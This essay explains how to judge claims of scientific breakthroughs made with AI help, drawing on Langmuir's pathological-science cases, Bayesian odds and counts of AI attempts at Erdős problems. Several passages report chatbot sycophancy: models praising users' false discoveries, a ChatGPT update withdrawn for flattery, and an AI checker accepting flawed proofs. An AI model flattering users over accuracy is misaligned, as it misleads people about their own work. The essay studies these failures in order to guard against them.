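# How to vet claims of scientific breakthroughs made with AI assistance

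## How honest scientists came to believe in effects that were not there

The American chemist Irving Langmuir used the name "pathological science" for honest research into effects that do not exist. The researchers deceive themselves first, then publish their measurements and often convince their colleagues. Langmuir, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1932 and spent most of his career in General Electric's research laboratories, described several such cases in a talk there in December 1953. He never published the talk, but Langmuir (1968), *Pathological Science*, is a transcript that a colleague, R. N. Hall, made from a poor disk recording after Langmuir's death. Scientists still use the talk when they try to tell a false discovery from a true one, and they have new reason to now that so many people do research with the help of artificial intelligence.

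The help mostly comes from language models, AI systems that have learned from a very large body of text and answer in text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. An agent is a language model with tools to search the literature, run code or direct an experiment over many steps. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe research agents that also carry a memory from one step to the next and usually include a critic. They add that developers finish a model's training by steering it toward answers that human raters prefer. Because people often prefer to hear that they are right, this training is one plausible source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A scientist with a mistaken idea once needed colleagues to keep it going, but can now get calculations,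 a theory, an answer to every objection and praise from a program in an afternoon. The program may also find the mistake. AI systems made many real discoveries in 2026, so knowing whether AI helped with a claim is not enough to settle it.

### Peaks a hundredth of a volt wide

In April 1929 Bergen Davis, a physicist at Columbia University, came to General Electric's laboratory in Schenectady to describe an experiment he and Arthur Barnes had been running. They sent alpha particles from polonium down a vacuum tube with a stream of electrons alongside. An alpha particle is a helium atom stripped of both its electrons, so it carries two positive charges. Electrons accelerated by about 590 volts travel at the same speed as the alpha particles, and Davis and Barnes reasoned that an alpha particle might then capture an electron. With its charge halved, it would bend only half as far in a magnetic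 field and miss the screen where the fully deflected particles landed. Barnes counted the landings by eye, watching through a microscope in a dark room for the tiny flash, or scintillation, that each one made on the zinc sulfide screen.

In the experiment, about 80 per cent of the particles appeared to capture an electron at 590 volts. The same happened at ten or twelve other voltages, including one near 325. These voltages matched the energy levels that Niels Bohr's theory of the atom gives for helium. Each peak in capture was a hundredth of a volt wide, so if Barnes moved the voltage by that much, capture fell from 80 per cent to nothing.

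One count took two minutes, and Barnes had to repeat it ten or fifteen times. Searching from 330 to 900 volts in steps of a hundredth of a volt would mean 57,000 settings and, at ten counts each, more than two years of counting around the clock. When the audience asked about this, Davis said that they had not searched that way. Some early results had agreed with Bohr's theory, so they then calculated where a peak ought to be and looked there. If it was not quite in place, they tried nearby voltages until they found it. Davis also said that the effect did not depend at all on the density of the electron current, and that the cathode, the hot filament that gives off the electrons, could be cooled to room temperature without losing the effect. Langmuir objected that there would then be hardly any electrons to capture. Davis answered that electrons were now known to be waves, so the wave was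 enough and the electron itself did not have to be there.

Whitney, a senior colleague of Langmuir's, wanted to supply Davis with Geiger counters, for perhaps several thousand dollars, to replace the counting by eye. Langmuir suggested going to look first. Two days later he and C. W. Hewlett, who built the laboratory's Geiger counters, were sitting in the dark at Columbia, letting their eyes adapt.

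Langmuir counted 50 or 60 flashes, Hewlett counted 70, and Barnes counted 230. Barnes had a rule against counting the bright flashes because he attributed them to radioactive contamination, but they were the alpha particles. He also treated every count as two minutes long, though Langmuir timed them at between one minute ten seconds and one minute fifty-five. An assistant named Hull set the voltage by reading hundredths of a volt off a meter whose scale ran from one to a thousand volts.

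Then Barnes looked for a peak. At 325.01 volts he counted 52, which was too low. At 325.02 he counted 48. He tried halfway between, at 325.015, and counted 107, which he took to be the peak. Langmuir whispered to Hull to shift the voltage by a tenth of a volt, ten times the width of the peak, and not to tell Barnes. Hull was amazed and said this would put it far off the peak, but Barnes still counted 96.

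Langmuir then tried a proper blind test, but his first attempt failed. He wrote out a random sequence of voltage on and voltage off for Hull to follow, and Barnes's counts matched it. However, Hull had nothing to adjust when the voltage was off, so he sat back in his chair, and Barnes could just make him out by the light of the meter. Langmuir then asked Hull to switch between 325 and 320 volts instead, and to take equal care adjusting the dial at both. After that, Barnes's readings had nothing to do with the voltage, and about half of the twelve he took were right, as expected by chance.

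Langmuir told Barnes that he was not measuring anything and never had been. Barnes replied at once that there was gas in the tube, and that a change of temperature must have bent the nickel plates out of line. Langmuir never doubted his honesty. Davis could not believe it either, because he said the first peaks had appeared before he and Barnes knew of any connection with Bohr's theory. Langmuir admitted that he never found an explanation for that. Davis read the paper to the National Academy of Sciences a few days later as planned. Langmuir wrote him a 22-page letter and sent a copy to Bohr, which headed off most attempts to repeat the work. One man in England who had not heard about the letter tried and could not confirm any of it. Barnes published a full paper eight months after the visit, according to a note in *Pathological Science* (Langmuir and Hall, 1989), the magazine printing of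 Langmuir's talk. In 1931 Davis and Barnes reported that they could not reproduce the effect and acknowledged that suggestion might have influenced the counts.

The reported effect was large, at 80 per cent, with sharp peaks where they were expected in theory, so someone who read only the paper would have had little reason to worry about weak signals. But the underlying observations were weak, because the observer had to decide each time whether a faint glimmer at the edge of the field counted as a flash.

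### Rays that did not need their prism

Langmuir had heard a similar story from the physicist R. W. Wood of Johns Hopkins University. In 1903 René Blondlot, a distinguished physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He reported that a hot wire inside an iron tube gave them off, and that they passed through aluminium but not iron. The rays were invisible, but they supposedly made a very faintly lit surface a little easier to see. Blondlot taught observers to sit in the dark for a long time and avoid looking straight at the surface, and he said a loud noise would spoil the effect. He also reported that people gave off N-rays, and that a brick left in the sun would store them and release them in the laboratory, although ten bricks worked no better than one.

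Other physicists quickly took up the subject. Hines (1996), in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, counts at least 30 papers claiming to confirm the rays in less than a year, and MIT Libraries (2011) put the total at nearly 300 articles on the subject by 1906. Researchers at several good laboratories could not see the rays. Wood went to France in the summer of 1904, according to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*. He reported on the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints in full.

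Wood's hosts first showed him a small electric spark that should have brightened when the rays fell on it. He saw no change, and they told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then offered to block the rays with his hand and have them say when he was doing it, and they never once got it right.

The experimenters next used an aluminium prism, which they said bent the N-rays and spread them into a spectrum, much as a glass prism spreads light. They located the bright and dark places in the spectrum by moving a strip of phosphorescent paint through it, and claimed to find places less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. But the rays entered through a slit about three millimetres wide by Wood's estimate (two in Langmuir's version), and a beam that wide blurs out such fine detail. The painted strip was itself half a millimetre wide. When Wood asked how this was possible, they told him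 it was one of the astonishing properties of the rays. He then removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenters still reported the bright and dark places in the same positions.

Wood then asked the experimenters to use the screen to tell which way round he had put the prism. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would be wrong three times in a row one time in eight, so this result alone does not prove much, but anyone who could really read positions to a tenth of a millimetre should have found the task easy. In a last experiment, a steel file held near the eyes made a dim clock face look clearer. He swapped the file for a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the clock face still looked clearer.

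Later versions of this story add details that are not in Wood's letter. Langmuir and many others say that Wood slipped the prism into his pocket, but the letter mentions no pocket and does not even name the laboratory. Tes' *Historic Blunders* adds a scene in which an assistant catches Wood putting the prism back, thinks he is removing it, and then fails to see any rays. That scene is not in the letter either. Because nobody noticed Wood remove the prism, we have only his word that he did. Wood's critics have also been criticized. Henry Bauer, a chemist at Virginia Tech, wrote in 2002 that one could plausibly accuse the people who denounced N-rays of misconduct, in a passage that Cold Fusion Now, an advocacy site, quotes at length. Even Langmuir thought it rather cruel of Wood to publish. But these disputes concern Wood's manners and the story's embellishments, and other evidence against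 the rays did not depend on his trick. The German physicists Rubens and Lummer had already failed to find them, and Hines, drawing on a history of the affair by M. Nye, notes that the French Academy received only one more confirming report in the years after the letter.

Wood also proposed a test that needed no trick. Water was thought to block N-rays, so the experimenters should seal wet paper in one of two identical-looking aluminium screens and dry paper in the other. For each photographic plate, one person would choose a screen and record the choice, and a second person, who did not know which screen it was, would expose the plate. After a dozen plates, they would compare the results with the record. Wood thought the test would take a day, but nobody had done it in a year of work on N-rays.

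### Six symptoms and what produces them

Langmuir drew up a list of six symptoms from these cases and a few others, such as the Allison effect (a supposed way to identify chemicals by a flicker of light). He explained some of the symptoms himself, and the cases suggest explanations for the others.

1. The strongest effect comes from a barely detectable cause, and a stronger cause does not strengthen it. This is what one should expect if the effect comes from the observer's belief that the cause is present. Belief does not increase with the number of bricks. Davis and Barnes got their peaks with the filament cold.

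2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or the investigator needs a great many measurements to bring it out. At a threshold people do not know whether they are seeing something, and whatever else they know settles the matter. Pringsheim, a German physicist who tried to repeat the N-ray work, found a neat demonstration. The observer waved a hand in front of dimly lit paper to check that the paper was visible, and saw the hand. He saw it equally well when the hand was behind the paper. He knew where his hand was, and that was enough.

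3. The investigators claim great accuracy. Barnes expected to measure the Rydberg constant, a basic number in atomic physics, more precisely than anyone had from the light of hydrogen. Real instruments scatter their readings. An observer who already knows the answer can return to it again and again, to as many decimal places as he has in mind.

4. They offer fantastic theories contrary to experience. An effect that does not exist has no reason to fit what physicists already know, so whoever believes in it has to build something new around it, such as an electron that can join an atom without being there.

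5. They meet criticism with excuses thought up on the spur of the moment. Barnes and his gassy tube are the model case. The usual name for this is an ad hoc rescue: an excuse invented after a failed test to save a claim, which predicts nothing new itself. It comes easily to someone who is certain of the effect, because then any failure has to be the fault of the apparatus.

6. The share of supporters rises to somewhere near half and then falls away to nothing. People who expect the effect can reproduce it and people who do not expect it cannot, so for a while both camps grow. Nothing accumulates, though, since there is nothing there to measure better.

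Selective rejection of data accompanies the second symptom and does as much damage. There are always reasons to throw out a doubtful measurement, and Langmuir thought that Davis and Barnes unknowingly kept or dropped their doubtful counts according to whether they fitted the theory. He gave another example from J. B. Rhine of Duke University, who studied extrasensory perception by having people guess cards. Chance gives an average of 5 right in a pack of 25, and Rhine's overall average was about 7. During a visit around 1934, Rhine showed Langmuir filing cabinets of low scores from tests with cards sealed in envelopes, which he had left out of his book. Rhine explained that people who disliked him had scored low to spite him, so it would be dishonest to let their scores pull the average down.

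Langmuir suspected that rejecting a small percentage of the data had produced the average of 7. He seems to have been right about the kind of error but to have underestimated its extent. Luck alone gives seven or more hits in a single run of 25 cards more than one time in five, but it will not produce an average of 7 over thousands of runs. To raise the average from 5 to 7 purely by discarding runs, Rhine would have had to throw out every run with fewer than six hits, which is about 62 runs in every 100. Either the rejection was on the scale of those filing cabinets, or something else was also wrong, such as how the cards were hidden.

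His nephew David Langmuir had a milder experience of the same thing. David and some friends tried the cards for many evenings, averaged well above 5, and were about to write to Rhine. They kept going a little longer, the average fell back to 5, and they never wrote. A group that had stopped two weeks earlier would have sent the letter, and Rhine might well have put it in his book.

Four decades later the chemist Denis Rousseau, who had helped to expose polywater, a supposed new form of water, condensed Langmuir's symptoms into two traits in *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (Rousseau, 1992). First, the effect is at the limit of detection or of statistical significance, often with no steady relation between its size and its cause. Second, the investigator is ready to disregard established theory, and either ignores objections or makes excuses. Rousseau then added a third trait that was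 not on Langmuir's list and called it the most important. The investigator never does the decisive test that could disprove the effect, and keeps doing other experiments first, which add a decimal place or try a variation. If an outsider does the test and it fails, the believers say that the outsider made a mistake or left out a key ingredient.

This addition fits both of the old cases well. Barnes ran controls with and without the voltage, and was proud of them, but he knew during each run whether the voltage was on. Blondlot's circle measured the prism's bending of the rays to two or three significant figures before anyone checked whether the prism mattered. This trait is also the easiest for an outsider to look for, because one can ask which experiment would have settled the matter, and whether anyone has done it, without having to judge whether a theory is fantastic.

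### What the list is worth as a test

Langmuir built his list by studying only failed discoveries and writing down what they had in common. To know whether those features help tell false discoveries from real ones, one also needs to know how often they appear in real discoveries.

Langmuir's symptoms do not fit even the failures perfectly. In the discussion after his talk, he conceded that the Davis–Barnes effect and N-rays had ended suddenly, so his two best cases lack the sixth symptom, a slow decline in support. That symptom is also recognisable only when the affair is nearly over, which is too late for the diagnosis to be useful.

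Bauer's 2002 essay is the sharpest attack on Langmuir's list of symptoms. Its title denies that pathological science is either misconduct or pathological. A reader's comment on Skepticblog (2012) quotes the main argument, which is that Langmuir never tried to show that the symptoms are always present in bad science, or that any one of them is enough to identify it, and that many praised pieces of research have one or more of them. Bauer was also defending the researchers behind cold fusion (a 1989 claim of nuclear fusion at room temperature), who he thought deserved better than the label, but his examples are sound whether or not he was right about them. According to extracts on Cold Fusion Now, experiments on semiconductors in the 1930s could not be repeated reliably because traces of impurity too small to detect at the time were changing the results. A physicist who blamed a failure on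 something odd in the sample would have sounded just like Barnes, but would have been right. Some eminent people thought lasers were impossible, and a few still thought so after one had been built.

Quasicrystals are perhaps the clearest example of a true discovery that looked wrong. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw five-fold symmetry in a diffraction pattern, the pattern of spots a crystal makes when a beam passes through it. A theorem of crystallography rules out this symmetry for any structure that repeats regularly, for much the same reason that regular pentagons can't tile a floor. Shechtman's colleagues were hostile for years. The theorem was correct, but they had wrongly assumed that every orderly solid must repeat. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. Anyone judging by the fourth symptom alone would have rejected the result.

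Bisht and colleagues use the same case to argue that an AI model that had learned the consensus from published papers would probably have dismissed Shechtman's pattern, because the pattern disagreed with nearly everything in the training data. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it on this case. Rejecting a true discovery in this way is the reverse of sycophancy, where a model accepts its user's false one. A researcher can't easily tell in advance which error a given model is more likely to make.

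The list therefore can't settle whether an effect is real, and Langmuir more or less agreed. He told one questioner that he did not want to depend on any single symptom, and gave Louis Pasteur's anthrax experiments as a contrast, because all 25 results matched Pasteur's predictions and were easy to see. When another audience member pointed out that the theory of relativity would also fit his criteria, since its evidence came from tiny shifts in the positions of stars near the sun, he answered that the resemblance was superficial and that time would tell. He said that the first reports that X-rays were waves might also have been wishful thinking and that one had to keep an open mind, but that within three or four years physicists were measuring the wavelengths precisely.

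Time usually shows whether an effect is real, but too slowly for an editor or funder who has to decide this month. A better defence of the list is that each symptom suggests where to look. If the readings depend on a faint judgement by eye, someone can hide the setting from the observer, as Langmuir did with Hull's help. If the strength of the cause seems not to matter, the experimenter can try ten bricks instead of one. If the accuracy looks too good, a reviewer can ask how a beam three millimetres wide can carry detail thirty times finer. These checks do not presume that the effect is false. A real effect will pass them and be better supported, and in both of the old cases they took less than a day.

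The chemist Nicholas Turro takes a similar view in *Toward a general theory of pathological science*. He writes that revolutionary and pathological claims both begin as a break with accepted theory, and that the more drastic the break, the likelier the claim is to end as one or the other. He considers it a warning sign when a researcher resists attempts to reproduce the result, or says that only certain people or one special system can produce it. The semiconductor physicists of the 1930s came close to this, since their results did depend on the sample. But unlike Barnes, they had an excuse that could be tested, because if impurities were to blame, purer samples should behave consistently. Barnes's excuse about bent plates led to no further experiment.

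Three patterns run through these cases, and each has a counterpart in work with a language model. The first is that the effects were small, at least at the point where somebody decided what to write down. Barnes faced that decision at every flash, and an agent that analyses the same data in a hundred different ways can face it even more often. The second is the ad hoc excuse. Barnes immediately blamed a gassy tube, and a model can produce a better-sounding excuse almost as fast. The third is enthusiasm. Asked whether a desire for publicity drove these people, Langmuir said he thought it played some part, but that the main motive was the ordinary scientific wish to make discoveries and understand things. Davis and Barnes had that wish, but they also had a visitor who was willing to sit in the dark with a stopwatch and whisper to the assistant. A researcher who works mostly with a sycophantic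 model may not get that kind of outside check until after announcing the result.

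## State the claim and set its starting odds

The claim that N-rays exist was too broad to test at once, so Wood tested a narrower one, that an observer could tell when a hand was blocking them. An AI-assisted announcement also needs to be narrowed to a testable claim before anyone argues about whether to believe it.

### One sentence that could be false

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions. Since 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, has collected them on a website, erdosproblems.com, which marks each one as open or solved. AI developers and hobbyists now use the list to test AI systems, so a typical headline is that an AI has solved an Erdős problem open for 45 years.

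Erdős and Ronald Graham posed Problem 1051 in 1980. The claim behind the headline is roughly that if whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on grow so fast that the number of digits about doubles from each to the next, then the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. A single sequence that grows this fast but gives a sum equal to such a fraction would refute the claim.

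The headline also suggests that the result matters and that an AI found it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved Problem 1051. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, its developers, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), rate each of their results on two scales, one for novelty and one for how much of the work the AI did. They rate the answer to 1051 as essentially autonomous but of only minor novelty. There is little doubt that the answer is correct, because *LeanMarathon* (2026) later translated the whole proof for Lean, software that checks mechanically whether every step of a formally written proof follows.

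A correct result can also come with a weak claim about what the AI contributed. In February 2026 OpenAI offered solutions to six of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not yet published. According to Feng and colleagues, experts accepted five of the six, but OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided the model and did not disclose how.

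Outside mathematics, the claim is often harder to put in a sentence. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025) advises people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot to state their hypothesis in a couple of sentences, with numbers, so that an experiment could contradict it. One reader objected that plenty of good science starts without a hypothesis, for instance when people build an instrument or search observations for patterns. That is true, but anyone who announces a result is making a claim, even if only that a pattern exists and that other people would find it in fresh data. In the cases eggsyntax had read, the ideas often failed to yield a testable hypothesis because they were loose descriptions that predicted nothing definite.

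With the sentence written, it is usually clear what kind of claim it is and what would settle it. The costs below are rough.

| Type of claim | Check that settles it | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A proof checker accepts every step and a specialist confirms that the formal statement matches the claim; failing that, specialists read the whole argument | Days to months of expert time; a few hundred dollars of computing for some machine-written formal proofs |
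| Explicit counterexample | Someone puts the object into the conjecture and calculates | Minutes to hours on an ordinary computer |
| Statistical finding | An analysis fixed in advance finds the effect again in new data | Weeks if the data exist, years if someone has to collect them |
| Simulation | Independently written code gives the same result, finer settings do not remove it, and measurements agree where anyone can make them | Days to weeks of programming and computing, plus any measurement |
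| Laboratory result | Another group repeats the work, and whoever takes the readings does not know which condition is which | Weeks to a year or more, plus materials |
| General theory | The theory predicts a measurement that accepted theory gets differently, and someone makes the measurement | Often years, and nothing to check until there is a prediction |

The right row depends on what has been produced. Erdős's Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. He conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra refuted this. The argument shows that sufficiently compact sets exist, but not how big they have to be, so it gives no explicit counterexample to test. It therefore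 has to be checked as a proof, and it passed that check in Lean.

Of the claims on the list, a general theory takes the least effort to produce in conversation and the most to check. Its author can usually make progress by picking one consequence that belongs in a higher row, such as a calculation that should give a known number or an effect that should appear in existing data.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

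An explicit counterexample takes so little time to check that nobody needs to estimate whether it is right. Most other checks take too much work to run on every claim, so an editor or a busy specialist has to choose which claims to check. That choice depends on the starting odds, which express how likely a claim of this kind is to be true before anyone examines its evidence. If one claim in a thousand is true, the starting odds are 1 to 999.

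Each piece of evidence then changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is a single multiplication:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

To turn odds of a to b back into a probability, divide a by a + b. The numbers in the example below are illustrative, and each row starts again from odds of 1 to 999.

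| Evidence | True claims that get it | False claims that get it | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise from the model that helped | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 1.03 to 999 | 0.103% |
| Approval by a fresh model | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |
| A passed formal check | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 900 to 999 | 47% |

In a hypothetical set of a million claims, 1,000 are true and 999,000 are false. The model that helped with the work praises 980 of the true claims and 949,050 of the false ones, so its praise barely changes the odds that a claim is true. A model that took no part in the work approves 900 true claims and 299,700 false ones. The formal check passes 900 true claims and 999 false ones, so a claim that passes is almost as likely to be true as false.

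Even warm, detailed praise is weak evidence here, because false claims get it almost as often as true ones. The fresh model rejects 10% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones, so a rejection divides the odds by seven, while an approval only triples them.

The 47% depends heavily on the assumption that only 0.1% of false claims pass the formal check. If 1% passed, the ratio would fall from 900 to 90 and the chance would drop to about 8%. A false claim could pass because of a fault in the checking software, but a more likely reason is that the statement that was checked differs from the one in the announcement. A reader with an hour to examine a formally checked result should therefore probably spend it comparing the two statements. The starting odds matter just as much. If they were 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 999, a formal check with the original ratio of 900 would bring the chance to 99%.

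Multiplying the factors for several checks assumes that the checks make their mistakes independently. If they do, approval by a fresh model and a passed formal check together multiply the odds by 3 × 900 = 2,700, which gives a chance of 73%. Ten approvals from ten fresh models multiply the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which gives a chance of 98%, even if no one has checked a line of the work. But models that learned from much the same text are likely to fall for the same well-written error. If the ten models always reach the same verdict, ten approvals multiply the odds by only 3, the same as one approval.

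The ratio for a second check has to be calculated from the claims that passed the first. If all the true claims that the first model approved also pass the second, and so do nine in ten of the false ones, the second approval has a ratio of about 1.1 instead of the 3 it would have had alone. A check that looks for a different kind of mistake keeps more of its value. After a formal check, another model's opinion of the algebra adds almost nothing, but a specialist who compares the formal statement with the original problem can find a mismatch that the software could not detect.

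### What survived from 700 Erdős problems

Starting odds have to come from counts that include failures. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give the fullest early count for mathematics in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a system built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then marked as open. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises, until a solution passes the check or the attempts run out.

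Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant problem, quickly narrowed these to 27 that deserved close study, which specialists then examined. The team could not definitively grade 12 of the 212, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct.

But 50 of those 63 correct answers addressed a problem that Erdős had not meant to ask. Often the wording allowed a reading that made the question trivial. Aletheia also misread some technical terms because it had not received the definitions on Bloom's site. In Problem 75, Erdős's own published wording was flawed. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as published, which was not easy but was not the one he intended. A proof checker would have passed a formal version of any of these 50 proofs.

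That left 13 answers that were correct and to the point. For five, Aletheia had found the solution already in the literature. For another four, it produced its own proof, but the team later found an earlier human solution. Only the remaining four were new, as far as the team could tell, and two of those answered only one part of a multi-part problem.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
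| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia considered potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Correct, on the intended question and apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

Counting all 13 as proofs of open problems would be misleading, since nine of the problems were not really open. Even four is an upper bound, because the team once counted nine new results and lowered the number as they and outside experts found older solutions. None of the reductions came from mathematical errors, and the team found searching the literature harder than checking the proofs. Feng and colleagues add that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and their companion paper rates all but Problem 1051 as having negligible novelty.

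The study also measured how reliable something close to a fresh model's approval was. Aletheia's checker had accepted all 200 graded answers, but 68.5% of them were flawed. This is not enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, because the team did not grade the attempts that the checker rejected. But someone who had heard in December 2025 only that Aletheia approved its own solution to an open Erdős problem could have put the odds that it was correct and new at 4 to 196, or about 1 to 49.

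### Later counts

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven started a database that records both successful and failed AI attempts at Erdős problems. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that the database showed success rates of one to two per cent, with the successes mostly on the easier problems.

In May, Google DeepMind announced in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) that an agent writing proofs in Lean had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem, and that the nine solved statements belonged to seven problems. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of those seven, and two others were still open. The discrepancy came from how the problems were counted,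 not from errors in the proofs. The same system proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, about 9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own test, published in September, is the most careful of these counts. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his list for their interest and difficulty, each hard enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget and no human help, and had to deliver the proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four resolved none. Astra also refuted Problem 1 in that run, but this cost $405, so they did not count it. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, the total rose to five, for more than $220,000 in all.

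AI systems improved more between December 2025 and September 2026 than these low percentages suggest. Most of Aletheia's successes were on obscure problems that few people had worked on, whereas specialists had tried for decades to solve many of the 68. The model behind Aletheia's 0.6% was also out of date within two months. In February the same agent, running on newer models, tried the ten First Proof problems, and a majority of the experts consulted judged six of its solutions correct, though they split five to two on one of them. Those problems were smaller, and each was known to have a solution. Aletheia's success rate was therefore 0.6% on one set of problems and 60% on another, so a base rate is of little use unless it is reported with the problems, the model and the date.

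These are all rates per attempt, but the public mostly sees a count of announcements, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI had helped to reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved since October, mostly by finding old solutions, but nobody knows how many attempts that took.

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, went through 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 and found 1,712 whose authors disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI. Those papers dealt with 717 named open problems, and their authors described 510 (71%) as fully resolved. That percentage is not AI's success rate, because people mostly write a paper when they think they have succeeded, and Jin and colleagues recorded what the authors reported without checking the mathematics. To make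 such figures usable, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) recommends that research groups publish how many problems they attempted, along with the failures and the runs they left out.

### Solitary users and research groups

Two very different groups of people now announce discoveries made with AI. People in the first group work alone and have long conversations with a chatbot, which tells them they have solved a major problem in physics or explained consciousness. They have usually published nothing in the field. eggsyntax writes that many more of these people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs. That seems right, but eggsyntax gives no count.

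*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. This is the nearest thing to a base rate for false discovery claims, but it covers all conversations, and in the great majority of them nobody claims to have discovered anything. It does not measure the share of discovery claims that are false, and neither do the 1 to 999 odds in the worked example.

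The other group is research teams whose models produced confirmed results in 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists, for example, the results on ten open problems that OpenAI released in August, all with Lean certificates. These teams usually start from a question that somebody else has stated precisely. They can try hundreds of problems, drop the failures without comment, and check the rest with a proof checker or outside experts before announcing anything. The solitary user typically has one idea, often a general theory, checked so far only in the conversation that produced it.

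Anyone who applied the solitary users' rate to the research teams would have dismissed OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, which leading mathematicians confirmed. A solitary user judged by the research teams' record would get credit for checks that nobody has run. Someone who trusts a team's announcements because the team checks every proof in Lean has already included that check in the starting odds, so multiplying by 900 because the latest proof passed would count the same evidence twice.

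Some people belong to neither group. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes Liam Price, who dropped out of college and says he cannot verify the proofs he gets from chatbots, and his friend Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 as the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had a proof of Problem 728. Barreto checked it with a formal verification tool, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. In May they co-authored a paper with Terence Tao and other established mathematicians that resolved Problem 1196. By credentials alone they would belong with the solitary users, but they worked on questions someone else had stated, Price had a fresh chatbot criticize each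 solution, and they found mathematicians willing to read the results.

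## Get an opinion the model has no reason to sweeten

Price's habit of taking each solution to a fresh chatbot is worth copying because it takes a few minutes and the chatbot that helped with the work is a poor judge of it. Part of the problem comes from how developers train these models, and part builds up during the conversation.

### Trained on approval

Developers usually use a second model, called a preference model, to train a chatbot to give answers people prefer. They collect people's judgements of the chatbot's answers, train the preference model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. If the raters even slightly favour flattering answers, the preference model learns that bias and the training spreads it to everything the chatbot writes.

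In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that was so flattering that users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Such ratings are a risky guide because people like being misled in this way. Sharma and colleagues found in feedback from Claude users that conversations likely to distort someone's view of reality got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did conversations in which the user had visibly come to believe something false.

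Ratings may not be the only cause. Sharma and colleagues also wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into bad answers of this kind, and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Giving it more answers to pick from barely changed the quality of its choices, so that preference model did little to either encourage or prevent the bad answers.

A long conversation makes the problem worse, because a chatbot bases each reply on everything said before it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, compares chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to a scene. Her comparison appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman. After forty exchanges that treat a theory as revolutionary, the reply that fits best is another that does the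 same. Opening a new chat does not always help, because ChatGPT may carry over details from old ones unless the user turns this off.

### Fifty requests for a reality check

The investigation concerned Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived outside Toronto and had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for things like recipes. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, a reversal Fortune (2025) covered on 1 May, so the conversation that followed was with the supposedly more balanced version.

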